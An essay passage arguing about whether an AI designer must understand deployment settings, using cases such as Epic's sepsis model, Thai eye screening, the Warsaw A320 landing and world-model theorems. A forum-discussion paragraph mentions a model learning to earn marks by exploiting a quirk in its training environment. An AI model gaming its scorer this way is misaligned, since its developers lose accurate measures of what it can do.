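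*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when eleven Thai clinics used the system. Over eight months, the researchers visited the clinics to observe and interview the nurses who did the screening.

Much of the trouble came from the photographs. The developers had trained the network on high-quality scans and, to keep its readings accurate, set it to reject any picture below a certain standard. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Suppose it rejects 20 pictures in 100 and reads 90 per cent of the rest correctly. Only 72 of the 100 pictures then get a correct reading, although accuracy on the accepted pictures is still 90 per cent.

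Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures of eyes they believed were healthy. The system also sent every picture over the internet for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

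The researchers responded by changing the procedure around the system. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the unreadable pictures alongside patients' records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. She also reports that nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

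The network seems to have kept its ability to grade pictures outside the laboratory. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, found 94.7 per cent accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists also read every image as a safeguard. If the job is to grade clear pictures, the system's competence arguably depended little on Thailand. But the health ministry wanted patients screened, and success at that depended on the lighting, the internet connection and the distance to the next clinic.

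### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is in more than half of American hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that its developers used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

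In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, from December 2018 to October 2019. They measured the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. They also counted what would happen if staff received an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6:

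- Stays with sepsis = 2,552
- Cases missed = 1,709, or 67 per cent
- Cases caught = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- Stays with an alert = 6,971
- Share of alerts that were correct = 843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12 per cent

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that they and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which the researchers thought imprecise and of little clinical use. Part of the gap between their results therefore comes from how each decided which patients had sepsis.

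Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, and those orders go into the patient's record. A model that uses the record can score well by picking up the doctor's suspicion, but its alerts then give the doctor no new information. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist there, suspected that Epic's sepsis model did this unintentionally. If she was right, the model's usefulness depended on how much the staff had already worked out.

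One hospital's result might reflect something unusual about that hospital, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external tests of the original model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from differences in how the tests were done.

A newer study removes much of that doubt. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition of sepsis and one method to 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The original model ran silently in the background, and its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its coefficients are fixed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the same formula did much better in some places than in others.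 This is the clearest medical evidence for premise 1.

The 2026 study was mainly about Epic's second version, released in 2022, which each hospital tunes on its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. Local tuning may explain some of the improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model, and no site ran an untuned copy for comparison.

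Even the tuned versions needed different thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of cases, staff at Michigan would have to act on scores of 14 and above, and staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta on scores of 37 and above. The scores are not strictly comparable, because each site had its own tuned version, but Epic could not have given all four sites the same threshold and expected the same result. With these thresholds, between 13 and 26 per cent of alerts were correct.

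Laboratory speed also mattered, because the new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude about 10 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 per cent at Michigan. They advise hospitals to test the model locally. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version and that more than 100 still used the original.

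### Breast screening in Britain

An AI system can perform well across several sites and still need adjusting for each one. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes Google's tests of an AI reader in the UK's National Health Service screening programme, where two people normally read each mammogram. On past mammograms from about 116,000 women at five screening services, the AI found more cancers than the original first reader (9.33 per thousand women, compared with 7.54), with no loss of specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. But the researchers had chosen a separate alert threshold for each service, because the women and the working methods differed.

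They then ran the system on 9,266 current cases at twelve London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed from the historical data used in training. The researchers monitored how many women the AI would recall for further tests and adjusted its threshold during the study.

In a separate study, 22 trained readers worked in pairs to settle disputed past cases, with access to the AI's assessment. They wrongly overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. The combined process was still no worse overall than two human readers, and it would need an estimated 46 per cent fewer readings. Both studies are Google's own accounts of its product, and neither shows what happens to patients when a clinic relies on it. But they do suggest that a good image-reading system can work in many places if somebody adjusts it to each one and the people using it know when to trust it.

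### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Such problems sometimes come from a mismatch between the training data and the place of use. For instance, doctors mark suspicious skin spots with surgical ink, and one network learned to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would tend to learn the same shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies a different cause, which can make two models trained in the same way fail differently.

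They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. In symbols, let R(f, P) be the average error of model f on data from the training source P, and R(f, Q) its error on data from the place of use, Q. Underspecification becomes a practical problem when

R(f₁, P) ≈ R(f₂, P) but R(f₁, Q) ≠ R(f₂, Q)

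for two models f₁ and f₂ that the same process could have produced. The test on P cannot separate them, so an arbitrary detail of the training, such as the random numbers it starts from, decides which one the developers get.

In a standard model of epidemics, infections early in an outbreak grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a patient is infectious. With made-up figures, β = 1.3 and D = 1 give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 3 per cent with the first pair and about 40 per cent with the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help to tell the two pairs apart, but more early case counts would hardly help.

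To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. On the usual test of everyday photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so copies two standard deviations below and above the average would score about 15 and 25 per cent. A copy's score on the usual test barely predicted its score on the pixelated one.

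The effect varied with the kind of damage. Brightening the pictures, for example, produced much smaller differences between the copies. A larger classifier with far more training data did better on damaged pictures, and its copies differed less on pixelated ones, but they still differed much more than would be expected from their scores on undamaged pictures. Both classifiers are old, so their exact figures may not apply to current systems.

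The authors repeated the experiment with ten copies of a network for diabetic retinopathy. The copies' results varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of such pictures did not easily explain the difference. The choice of copy could therefore matter little to a clinic with a familiar camera but a good deal to one with the new camera. For premise 1, the important point is that the clinic's equipment helps to determine which copies are good enough.

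### Systems that depend on little outside them

A correct method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, gives the right answers in every country and for every user. The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 grids takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven, and anyone can confirm it by writing out the algebra. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a program that searches for such methods, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 grids with 47 multiplications in an arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, where the previous best was 49. The surroundings still have some influence, because how fast a method runs depends on the computer chip.

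Chess engines are similar, even though an opponent tries to beat them. The opponent can make only legal moves, and the engine can practise against those entirely on a computer. Researchers deliberately looking for weaknesses have still found strange strategies that reliably beat some Go programs far stronger than any human player. But a player who uses an engine only to study old games has no reason to look for such weaknesses.

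Protein structure predictors such as AlphaFold also work under stable rules, the laws of physics and chemistry, and proteins do not change how they fold in response to the program's predictions. But checking a prediction in a laboratory is slower and less certain than checking a line of algebra, and a protein may change its shape when it meets another molecule. Both make the surroundings matter a little more than they do for matrices.

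These systems have stable rules and checkable answers, and nobody gains by defeating them in ordinary use. The sepsis model lacks the first two advantages, because hospitals change and experts disagree about who has sepsis, and a fraud detector lacks all three.

### A scale of dependence

Premise 1 is therefore better understood as a matter of degree. A system seems to depend more on its surroundings when its task involves human users, adversaries, change over time, or errors that harm some people more than others. The ratings below are rough judgements.

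| System | Users affect the result | Someone gains by defeating it | Conditions change | Cost of an error differs between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication method | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Chess engine for studying games | Hardly | No | No | Hardly |
| Protein structure predictor | A little | No | A little | A little |
| Retinal or breast scan reader | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
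| Sepsis model | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Card-fraud detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Users matter because they supply a system's inputs and decide what to do with its outputs. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that general chatbots identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy in the laboratory, but volunteers who consulted them got worse results than people who used a Google search, because of how the volunteers asked their questions. A specialised system that relies on people to describe their symptoms could fail in the same way.

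Adversaries make past data a poor guide, as the card thieves showed. Ordinary change has a milder effect, and developers can often correct for it, as they did with the London mammograms. The best threshold depends on the consequences of errors, for clinics as well as for the bank. A patient who lives beside the eye hospital may lose an hour to an unnecessary referral, while a farm worker in another district may lose a day's wages.

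A system's place on the scale depends on its use as much as on its technology. If a website uses a chess engine to catch cheats, the engine gains adversaries, and a false accusation may do far more harm to a professional than to a casual player. People can also arrange the surroundings to make a system's errors less harmful. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England, which found that software could cost-effectively replace the first human grader. In that arrangement, people assess every case the software marks as diseased and recheck a random tenth of those it clears. The screening service still depends on its surroundings, but its organisers do some of the work of making the software fit.

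Premise 1 holds for the sepsis model, the scan readers and the fraud detector, but only weakly for matrix methods, chess engines and protein predictors. The medical studies cannot show how many of the systems in demand across an economy fall near each end of the scale. But the proposal's supporters want an AI designer that can supply all of them, and many ordinary requests, including those from hospitals and banks, will involve several of the four features at once.

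## Whether the designer itself must understand those surroundings

According to premise 2, an AI designer must model the deployment environment to design a competent system for it. Epic's second sepsis model gives some reason to doubt this, because each hospital tunes it on its own past patients, so it can fit a hospital its developers never studied. But several mathematical results seem to support the premise, and the oldest of them was written with designers in mind.

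### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) imagined someone designing traffic control for an airport. The designer starts by building a model of the flights and worries that the work will prove useless. They wanted to remove this worry by proving that good control requires a model.

In their theorem, S stands for events in the system, R for the regulator's responses and Z for the outcomes that follow from the two together. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

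H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome never varies, and it grows as the outcomes become more spread out. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always responds to the same event in the same way, so that a function from S to R describes its behaviour.

For example, suppose a heating controller sets the boiler to high on cold days, low on mild days and off on hot days, and the room is always at 20 degrees. If it sometimes chose high on a mild day, the room would sometimes reach 26 degrees and the entropy would rise. The rule that assigns one boiler setting to each kind of day is the function, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a function a model of the system.

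Critics think this stretches the word "model". John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, objects in the forum post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that the regulator may even act the same way in every state. A boiler stuck on low would then be a "model" of the weather if the low setting kept the room at 20 degrees in all weathers. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a controller that held the room at 40 degrees would score as well as one that held it at 20.

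In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that covers every successful regulator, including one that senses only part of its environment. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. However, the interpretation comes partly from the observer, and the beliefs may be trivial.

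Wentworth's own correction is more demanding. His regulator receives some information early, chooses what to keep, and only later learns its task. Suppose it must decide optimally while storing as little as possible, and the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in what it learned could matter to one of them. It must then store exactly the probabilities that the early information supports for each state of the system. An AI designer that accepts any request is in a similar position, because it does not know what the next client will want. But the result depends on the regulator having to store the information before it knows its task. A designer that can ask a bank for records after the bank makes its request does not need to know about banks beforehand.

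### No-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems are more directly relevant to the designer, because they concern the choice of a method. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It shows that all search methods of a certain broad kind perform equally well on average over all possible problems, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains. Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from labelled examples. On average over all ways of sorting things into two classes, every method classifies 50 per cent of unseen examples correctly.

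For example, suppose a detector has learned from some labelled payments and must now classify two new ones as honest or fraudulent. The two payments have four possible pairs of labels. If the detector predicts "honest" for both, it gets two right for one pair, one right for two pairs and none right for the last, an average of one out of two. Any other prediction has the same average, however much the detector learned from the earlier payments, because all four pairs are equally likely under the theorem's assumptions.

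So a method can do better than chance only if it assumes that some problems are more likely than others. This doesn't necessarily support premise 2, because the assumption can be very general. For example, a payment that closely resembles a hundred known frauds is probably a fraud too. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure and that neural networks suit this structure well. If so, a designer can use a standard network for payments, scans and cassava leaves without knowing much about any of them. The theorems also don't show how to find the right assumptions, as *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes. A designer could work them out from knowledge of the subject, or it could try several methods and see which does best on real data.

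### Theorems about world models

Two more recent results, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, use a stronger notion of a model than Conant and Ashby did. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model represents what affects what well enough to predict the results of a change.

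Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To judge patients' risks well from the first day, without trial and error, she must know how the treatment acts on the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that matched her would need the same knowledge.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to any variable in its environment, and it must know which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the decision must not affect the result by altering the environment. This last condition excludes a fraud detector if thieves react to it, although Richens and Everitt expect that they can extend the proof to such cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the model that can be recovered from its behaviour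 has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues concerns an agent that can achieve many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent sees everything, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals may have up to n steps, and for each goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

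|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if n is 11, 0.07 if n is 101 and 0.02 if n is 1,001. The longer the plans an agent can carry out, the more accurate the model its behaviour must contain.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice. Imagine a robot that will try a sticky door ten times. It can press a red button and succeed if the door opens at most three times, or press a blue one and succeed if the door opens more than three times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. The experimenter repeats the offer with four, five, six and so on in place of three. If the door opens on 70 per cent of tries, the robot will switch from blue to red when the number reaches seven. From that switch, the experimenter can roughly infer the probability of the door opening that is implicit in the robot's behaviour.

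Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on artificial agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error. They found one exception to the theorem, since an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without containing a model of its environment. Their theorem therefore has little bearing on a scan reader that gives one score and stops, although the 2024 theorem does cover single decisions.

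Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes, however, that the earlier theorems assume the agent already knows which task or environment it faces. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

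### A model in the system or in its designer

The regulator and world-model theorems are all about the system that acts. A fraud detector that stays competent as conditions change may have to contain a model of its surroundings, but it may have learned that model from data, so its designer may not have one. Conant and Ashby allowed for this when they wrote that a model might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". AlphaFold is a real example. Richens and Everitt cite a finding that its accurate predictions had not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. Its builders knew a lot about proteins, but they lacked an explanation of folding and did not have to give it one.

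Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced the hawk's eye, which suits the behaviour of light and the movements of mice, without understanding either. Animals had offspring that varied at random, those that saw better tended to leave more descendants, and the improvements accumulated. If a process with no model at all can design an eye, premise 2 can't be a general truth about design.

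Natural selection, however, tests every variant in the place where the animal lives. For a designer that can't do this, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that if a training procedure produces systems that work well under each of a wide range of changes, the necessary causal model must follow from the data the procedure received and any assumptions its makers built in. Records of which things occur together are not, in general, enough to determine which causes which.

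Suppose a sepsis model treats antibiotic orders as a warning sign. The records used to develop it may not show whether that sign would still work at a hospital that gives antibiotics to every surgical patient. A developer could check this with data from that hospital, but without such data would have to know why doctors order antibiotics. Data from the place of use can therefore substitute for the designer's understanding, which is needed most when those data are missing.

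### Designing by search

Engineers have built programs that design in much the same way as natural selection. Neural architecture search is an early example. In a version that Google researchers published in 2016, a controller proposes a network's features, such as the number and size of its layers. Another program trains that network on labelled pictures and measures its accuracy on pictures not used in training. The controller then adjusts to propose designs like the successful ones more often. After thousands of rounds it proposes good networks, though no part of the process understands what the pictures show.

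People still supplied the building blocks. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, removed most of them and searched for whole learning algorithms made from basic mathematical operations. It starts with a population of empty programs and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a few programs at random and takes the one with the best score.
2. It copies that program and changes the copy at random, for instance by adding or deleting an instruction.
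3. It scores the copy by letting it learn some small tasks and testing it on new examples.
4. It adds the copy to the population and discards the oldest program.

In this way it rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method of training them.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, replaces random changes with suggestions from large language models. A person describes the problem, writes a simple program that solves it badly, and supplies an evaluator to score programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the loop that follows. The system puts some of the better programs so far into a prompt, the language models propose changes to the code, and the evaluator scores the new programs. The system keeps the correct programs with the highest scores, along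 with some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one idea, and then repeats the process.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 (7 × 7) that Strassen's method needs when applied twice. By Google DeepMind's own figures, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and faster code that it found cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 per cent.

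*CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also did better than two other open systems on six of nine problems when all had the same budget. The 2026 work applies the approach more widely. For example, *CVEvolve* (2026) searches for algorithms that process scientific data, and the encryption project uses AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on data that stay encrypted.

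AutoML-Zero counts against premise 2 because it designed learning algorithms without a model of their use. AlphaEvolve is a less clear case, since its language models were trained on text about almost everything. In both cases, however, people decided what counted as a good design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that subject experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring methods that led it to valid solutions. Mathematics has unusually clear standards of success, so a bank could expect at least as much work.

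Search also needs many trials. AutoML-Zero can score thousands of small programs a second on one processor core. If a bank had to run each fraud detector for a month on live payments to learn its real effect, testing 1,000 designs one after another would take 83 years. Testing several at once would shorten this but would expose more customers to bad detectors. The bank could instead score the designs on old payments, which takes seconds but shows only what thieves used to do. It could also score them on a simulation of thieves and customers, but whoever wrote the simulation would need the knowledge that the search lacks.

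### Does a good writing system need a designer who writes well?

A participant in an online forum asked whether a superhuman AI researcher would have to be a superhuman creative writer to improve the creative writing of future models. Another participant thought it wouldn't, because human researchers don't have to be great writers either. He thought the vast amount of text on the internet would be enough to build a superb writing system without much understanding of writing. He conceded that judgements of writing are subjective and that the data might have to come from somewhere.

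His reply is convincing about skill. The developers of the strongest chess programs could not beat them, and a researcher can train a model on novels without being able to write a novel. Judging the result without knowledge of the subject is harder, because a developer who can't tell a fresh metaphor from a stale one has to rely on readers who can.

In a related discussion, a critic said that building a training environment (a set of tasks with a scorer, on which a model practises) is a narrow skill only for someone who already knows the field well. He made an exception for fields with a simple and reliable measure of success. He also said that an engineer can spot unstable training in any field, but needs to know the particular field to notice that a model has learned to earn marks by exploiting a quirk in the environment.

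A defender of automated training answered that the AI needs only enough expertise to choose and pose a problem, which is less than it needs to solve one. Training on each problem then teaches it enough to pose a harder one. This may well work, but the AI would still be acquiring knowledge of each field. The participant who thought creative writing unnecessary conceded something similar, since he expected superhuman AI researchers to match people at most basic mental tasks, including learning quickly, and so to be able to learn almost anything. On that view, a designer can start a job knowing nothing about banks only because it can learn about them quickly.

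### What must be known at each step

The answer to premise 2 differs from step to step in the making of a specialised system.

| Step | What somebody must know | Whether data or trials can replace the designer's understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task and the measure of success | What the clients want and whom errors harm | Hardly, though people can supply the answer |
| Gathering and labelling data | How the records arose and whether they resemble the place of use | Partly, if there are data from that place |
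| Choosing an architecture and training | Which methods tend to work | Largely, through search with a scorer |
| Testing | How real use may differ from the test | Partly, through a trial on site |
| Deployment, monitoring and revision | What users do with the results and what may change | Partly, once somebody has decided what to measure |

Premise 2 is false for the technical steps in the middle. In the other steps, the clients' staff or an on-site trial can supply much of the knowledge. A more defensible premise is that the designer must understand whatever the people, data and trials do not supply.

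If people make the decisions that require knowledge of the bank, the AI designer needs very little of that knowledge, but people will have to do this work again for every specialised system the economy needs. If the AI designer makes those decisions, it must have the knowledge or be able to acquire it. Even if it started each job from the same saved state, as Drexler suggests, it could still learn as much about the next client as it had about the last.

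## Whether a written specification can close the design task

People can supply the knowledge an AI designer lacks, about banks or hospitals for example, by writing down everything the new system must do. If this specification is complete, the designer can build the system from it, and only the person who wrote it needs to understand banks or hospitals. One of Drexler's central arguments depends on something like this specification.

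### Drexler's bounded task

Drexler claims that optimising an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. The designer he has in mind works "for a given task using given machine resources within an acceptably short time" and does not have to act on the world or pursue open-ended projects. He applies the same reasoning to designing the systems that design systems. In a 2018 talk, he described AI research and development as a collection of "relatively narrow technical tasks".

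Much depends on what counts as a "given" task. The closed version of the fraud task counts, but the open version does not until somebody has turned it into a closed one.

Drexler's distinction between basic technology and applications helps to show where tasks are already defined. The products of basic research are used in further research, and people outside the process can set its goals, judge its results and watch for danger. Drexler sets application development aside as "beyond the scope of the present discussion", but elsewhere in his report he writes that developing a new service requires understanding its purpose. Developers learn that purpose from people's requests, their inferred preferences and experience with the product in use.

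The bounded-task claim is therefore plausible for a designer that already has a definite task, but it does not explain how a bank's wish becomes one. In Drexler's imagined design system, a separate layer handles that step by turning informal descriptions into technical specifications before the core generates, simulates and scores designs.

### How a specification connects a machine to a wish

Software engineers have studied this step for decades. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine that developers build from the environment in which people will judge its effects. (This is Michael Jackson, an English software theorist.) He and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist, worked out a relation between three kinds of statement:

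S, K ⊢ R

R is the requirement, the effect in the world that the customers want. S is the specification, which states how the machine must behave at its inputs and outputs. K is the set of assumptions about the environment that must be true if a machine that meets S is to achieve R. The symbol ⊢ means "entail", so R follows logically from S and K, with no further facts about the world. Zave recalls that their paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997) treated the environment as "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

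Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants it to stop level with the floor, but the control program cannot observe the car directly. It can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Two facts about the equipment fill the gap. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. S can therefore be a simple rule, to switch off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on:

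- Position when the sensor comes on = −8.25 inches
- Distance the car still travels = 8 inches
- Final position = −8.25 + 8 = −0.25 inches

The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If worn brakes let it travel 10 inches after the motor stopped, it would come to rest 1.75 inches too high, and passengers might trip even though the program still satisfied S.

Some requirements have no adequate specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program can do this without changes to the equipment. A bank might similarly ask for a fraud detector that never refuses the real cardholder. If a thief's payment looks exactly like a customer's in the records, the bank needs another source of information, such as a confirmation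 by phone, rather than a better detector.

When S does exist, it is very useful to the proposal's defenders. Jackson writes that programmers can then reason about their software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement. *Engineering and Software Engineering*, a later essay by Jackson, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who called the specification a "logical 'firewall'" between two problems. The "pleasantness problem" is whether people would like a machine that meets the specification, and Dijkstra recommended psychology and experiment for it. The "correctness problem" is how to design such a machine, for which he recommended manipulating symbols. An AI designer given such a specification would have only the correctness problem to solve.

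Jackson finds the argument attractive but rejects it. Even a programmer whose task is to print the first thousand prime numbers must know what a prime number is, so a specification relies on the reader's knowledge of its subject. For software that acts on the physical world, he thinks a clean separation is impossible, because control passes back and forth between the program and the things around it. The first objection barely weakens the proposal, since prime numbers are a bounded subject. The second seems too strong, because a usable specification exists for his own example of a lift. The lift does show, though, that a specification is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

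### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. The textbook chapter *Reliability requirements* describes how the brakes did not work for nine seconds after touchdown. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft by directing the engines' thrust forwards. The aircraft overshot the runway, struck an embankment and burst into flames. Two people died (Ladkin, 1995, *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*).

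The safety feature had a good purpose, because reverse thrust in the air is catastrophic. But software can't observe directly whether an aircraft is flying. In slides for a conference talk, Jackson (2018), in *a new way to think about specifications*, reduces the case to symbols. (This is Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT.) With the missing assumption added, and with ⇔ meaning "exactly when", the statements are:

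- R: reverse thrust is disabled ⇔ the aircraft is airborne
- S: reverse thrust is disabled ⇔ the wheels send no pulses
- K: the wheels send no pulses ⇔ the aircraft is airborne

If K is true, S entails R, but K can be false on a wet runway. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that an aircraft may hydroplane at touchdown, with its tyres riding on a layer of water. The wheels then fail to spin and send no signal. The software treats the aircraft as airborne and disables reverse thrust just when the pilots need it.

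The real A320 also used the weight on its landing gear, so its logic was more complicated than these three lines. The inquiry found that the braking software had worked as specified, so no amount of checking the program against S could have revealed the fault. Finding it required someone to think about tyres, water and how pilots land, because a firm touchdown makes hydroplaning less likely.

### Which facts belong in K

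A defender of the proposal could answer that tyres and water are still part of aviation. If every assumption came from such an identifiable field, an AI could write K with bounded knowledge. In his 1997 paper, Jackson doubts that the assumptions are so limited. He writes that an "unbounded collection of considerations" may bear on any statement about the environment. A general statement may therefore have any number of exceptions. If he is right, writing K is itself a domain-general problem.

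A fact that seems unrelated to a system can matter to its design. van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a handbrake controller that should release the brake when the driver wants to set off. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when engine speed rises. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so turning it on in a car parked on a hill might release the brake. Jackson had suggested that engineers should study only the subject matter of their problem, which wouldn't seem to include air conditioning here. Security widens the subject further, because engineers must also consider what an attacker might do.

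Van Lamsweerde separates assumptions by how far they can be trusted. A law of nature always holds. A hypothesis such as "nobody uses a handbrake below −50°" is usually safe but could fail. An expectation is about what people will do, for example that drivers will press the accelerator when they want to set off. A program cannot make people meet an expectation, though an organisation may be able to train them to do so.

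K also has to describe the world as it will be after the machine arrives. Jackson notes that new systems change their surroundings, and that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. This matters greatly for the bank. Suppose it loses £90 on each of 1,000 daily frauds if it does nothing, and wants to bring its losses down to £30,000 a day:

- R: fraud costs the bank no more than £30,000 a day
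- S: the detector catches at least 70 per cent of the frauds in a file of past payments
- K: future frauds will be as numerous and costly as those in the file, and as easy to catch

Together S and K entail R, because the bank would lose 300 × £90 = £27,000. If thieves learn to avoid the detector and it then catches only 35 per cent of frauds, the bank will lose 650 × £90 = £58,500. S remains true, because the detector will still catch 70 per cent of the frauds in the file, but R fails because the thieves' response to the detector has made K false.

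Even the words in K need careful definition. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, an indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. Jackson explains that the indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. The mistake contributed to the accident, and he thinks an exact definition of "shut" would have made it harder to make. He has similar doubts about "flight" in an airline's software, since a flight may be cancelled or split between two planes. The bank has the same problem with "fraud", since a customer may make a payment herself after a thief has deceived her, or a teenager may use a parent's card without asking. The people who label the file have to decide whether these cases are fraud, and the detector will learn whatever they decide.

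### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Aviation also provides a case where engineers could write much of K mathematically. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of a family that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored.

Its development relied on models of both aircraft and pilots. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings to build statistical models of how aircraft turn, climb and change speed when they come near each other, then used these models to generate large numbers of artificial encounters for testing. Aviation already had a standard assumption that pilots begin to follow a first alert after about five seconds, and the designers of the ACAS family also allowed this delay to vary at random. They assigned a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an unnecessary alert. A computer then worked backwards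 from the possible ends of an encounter to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stored the advice in a table.

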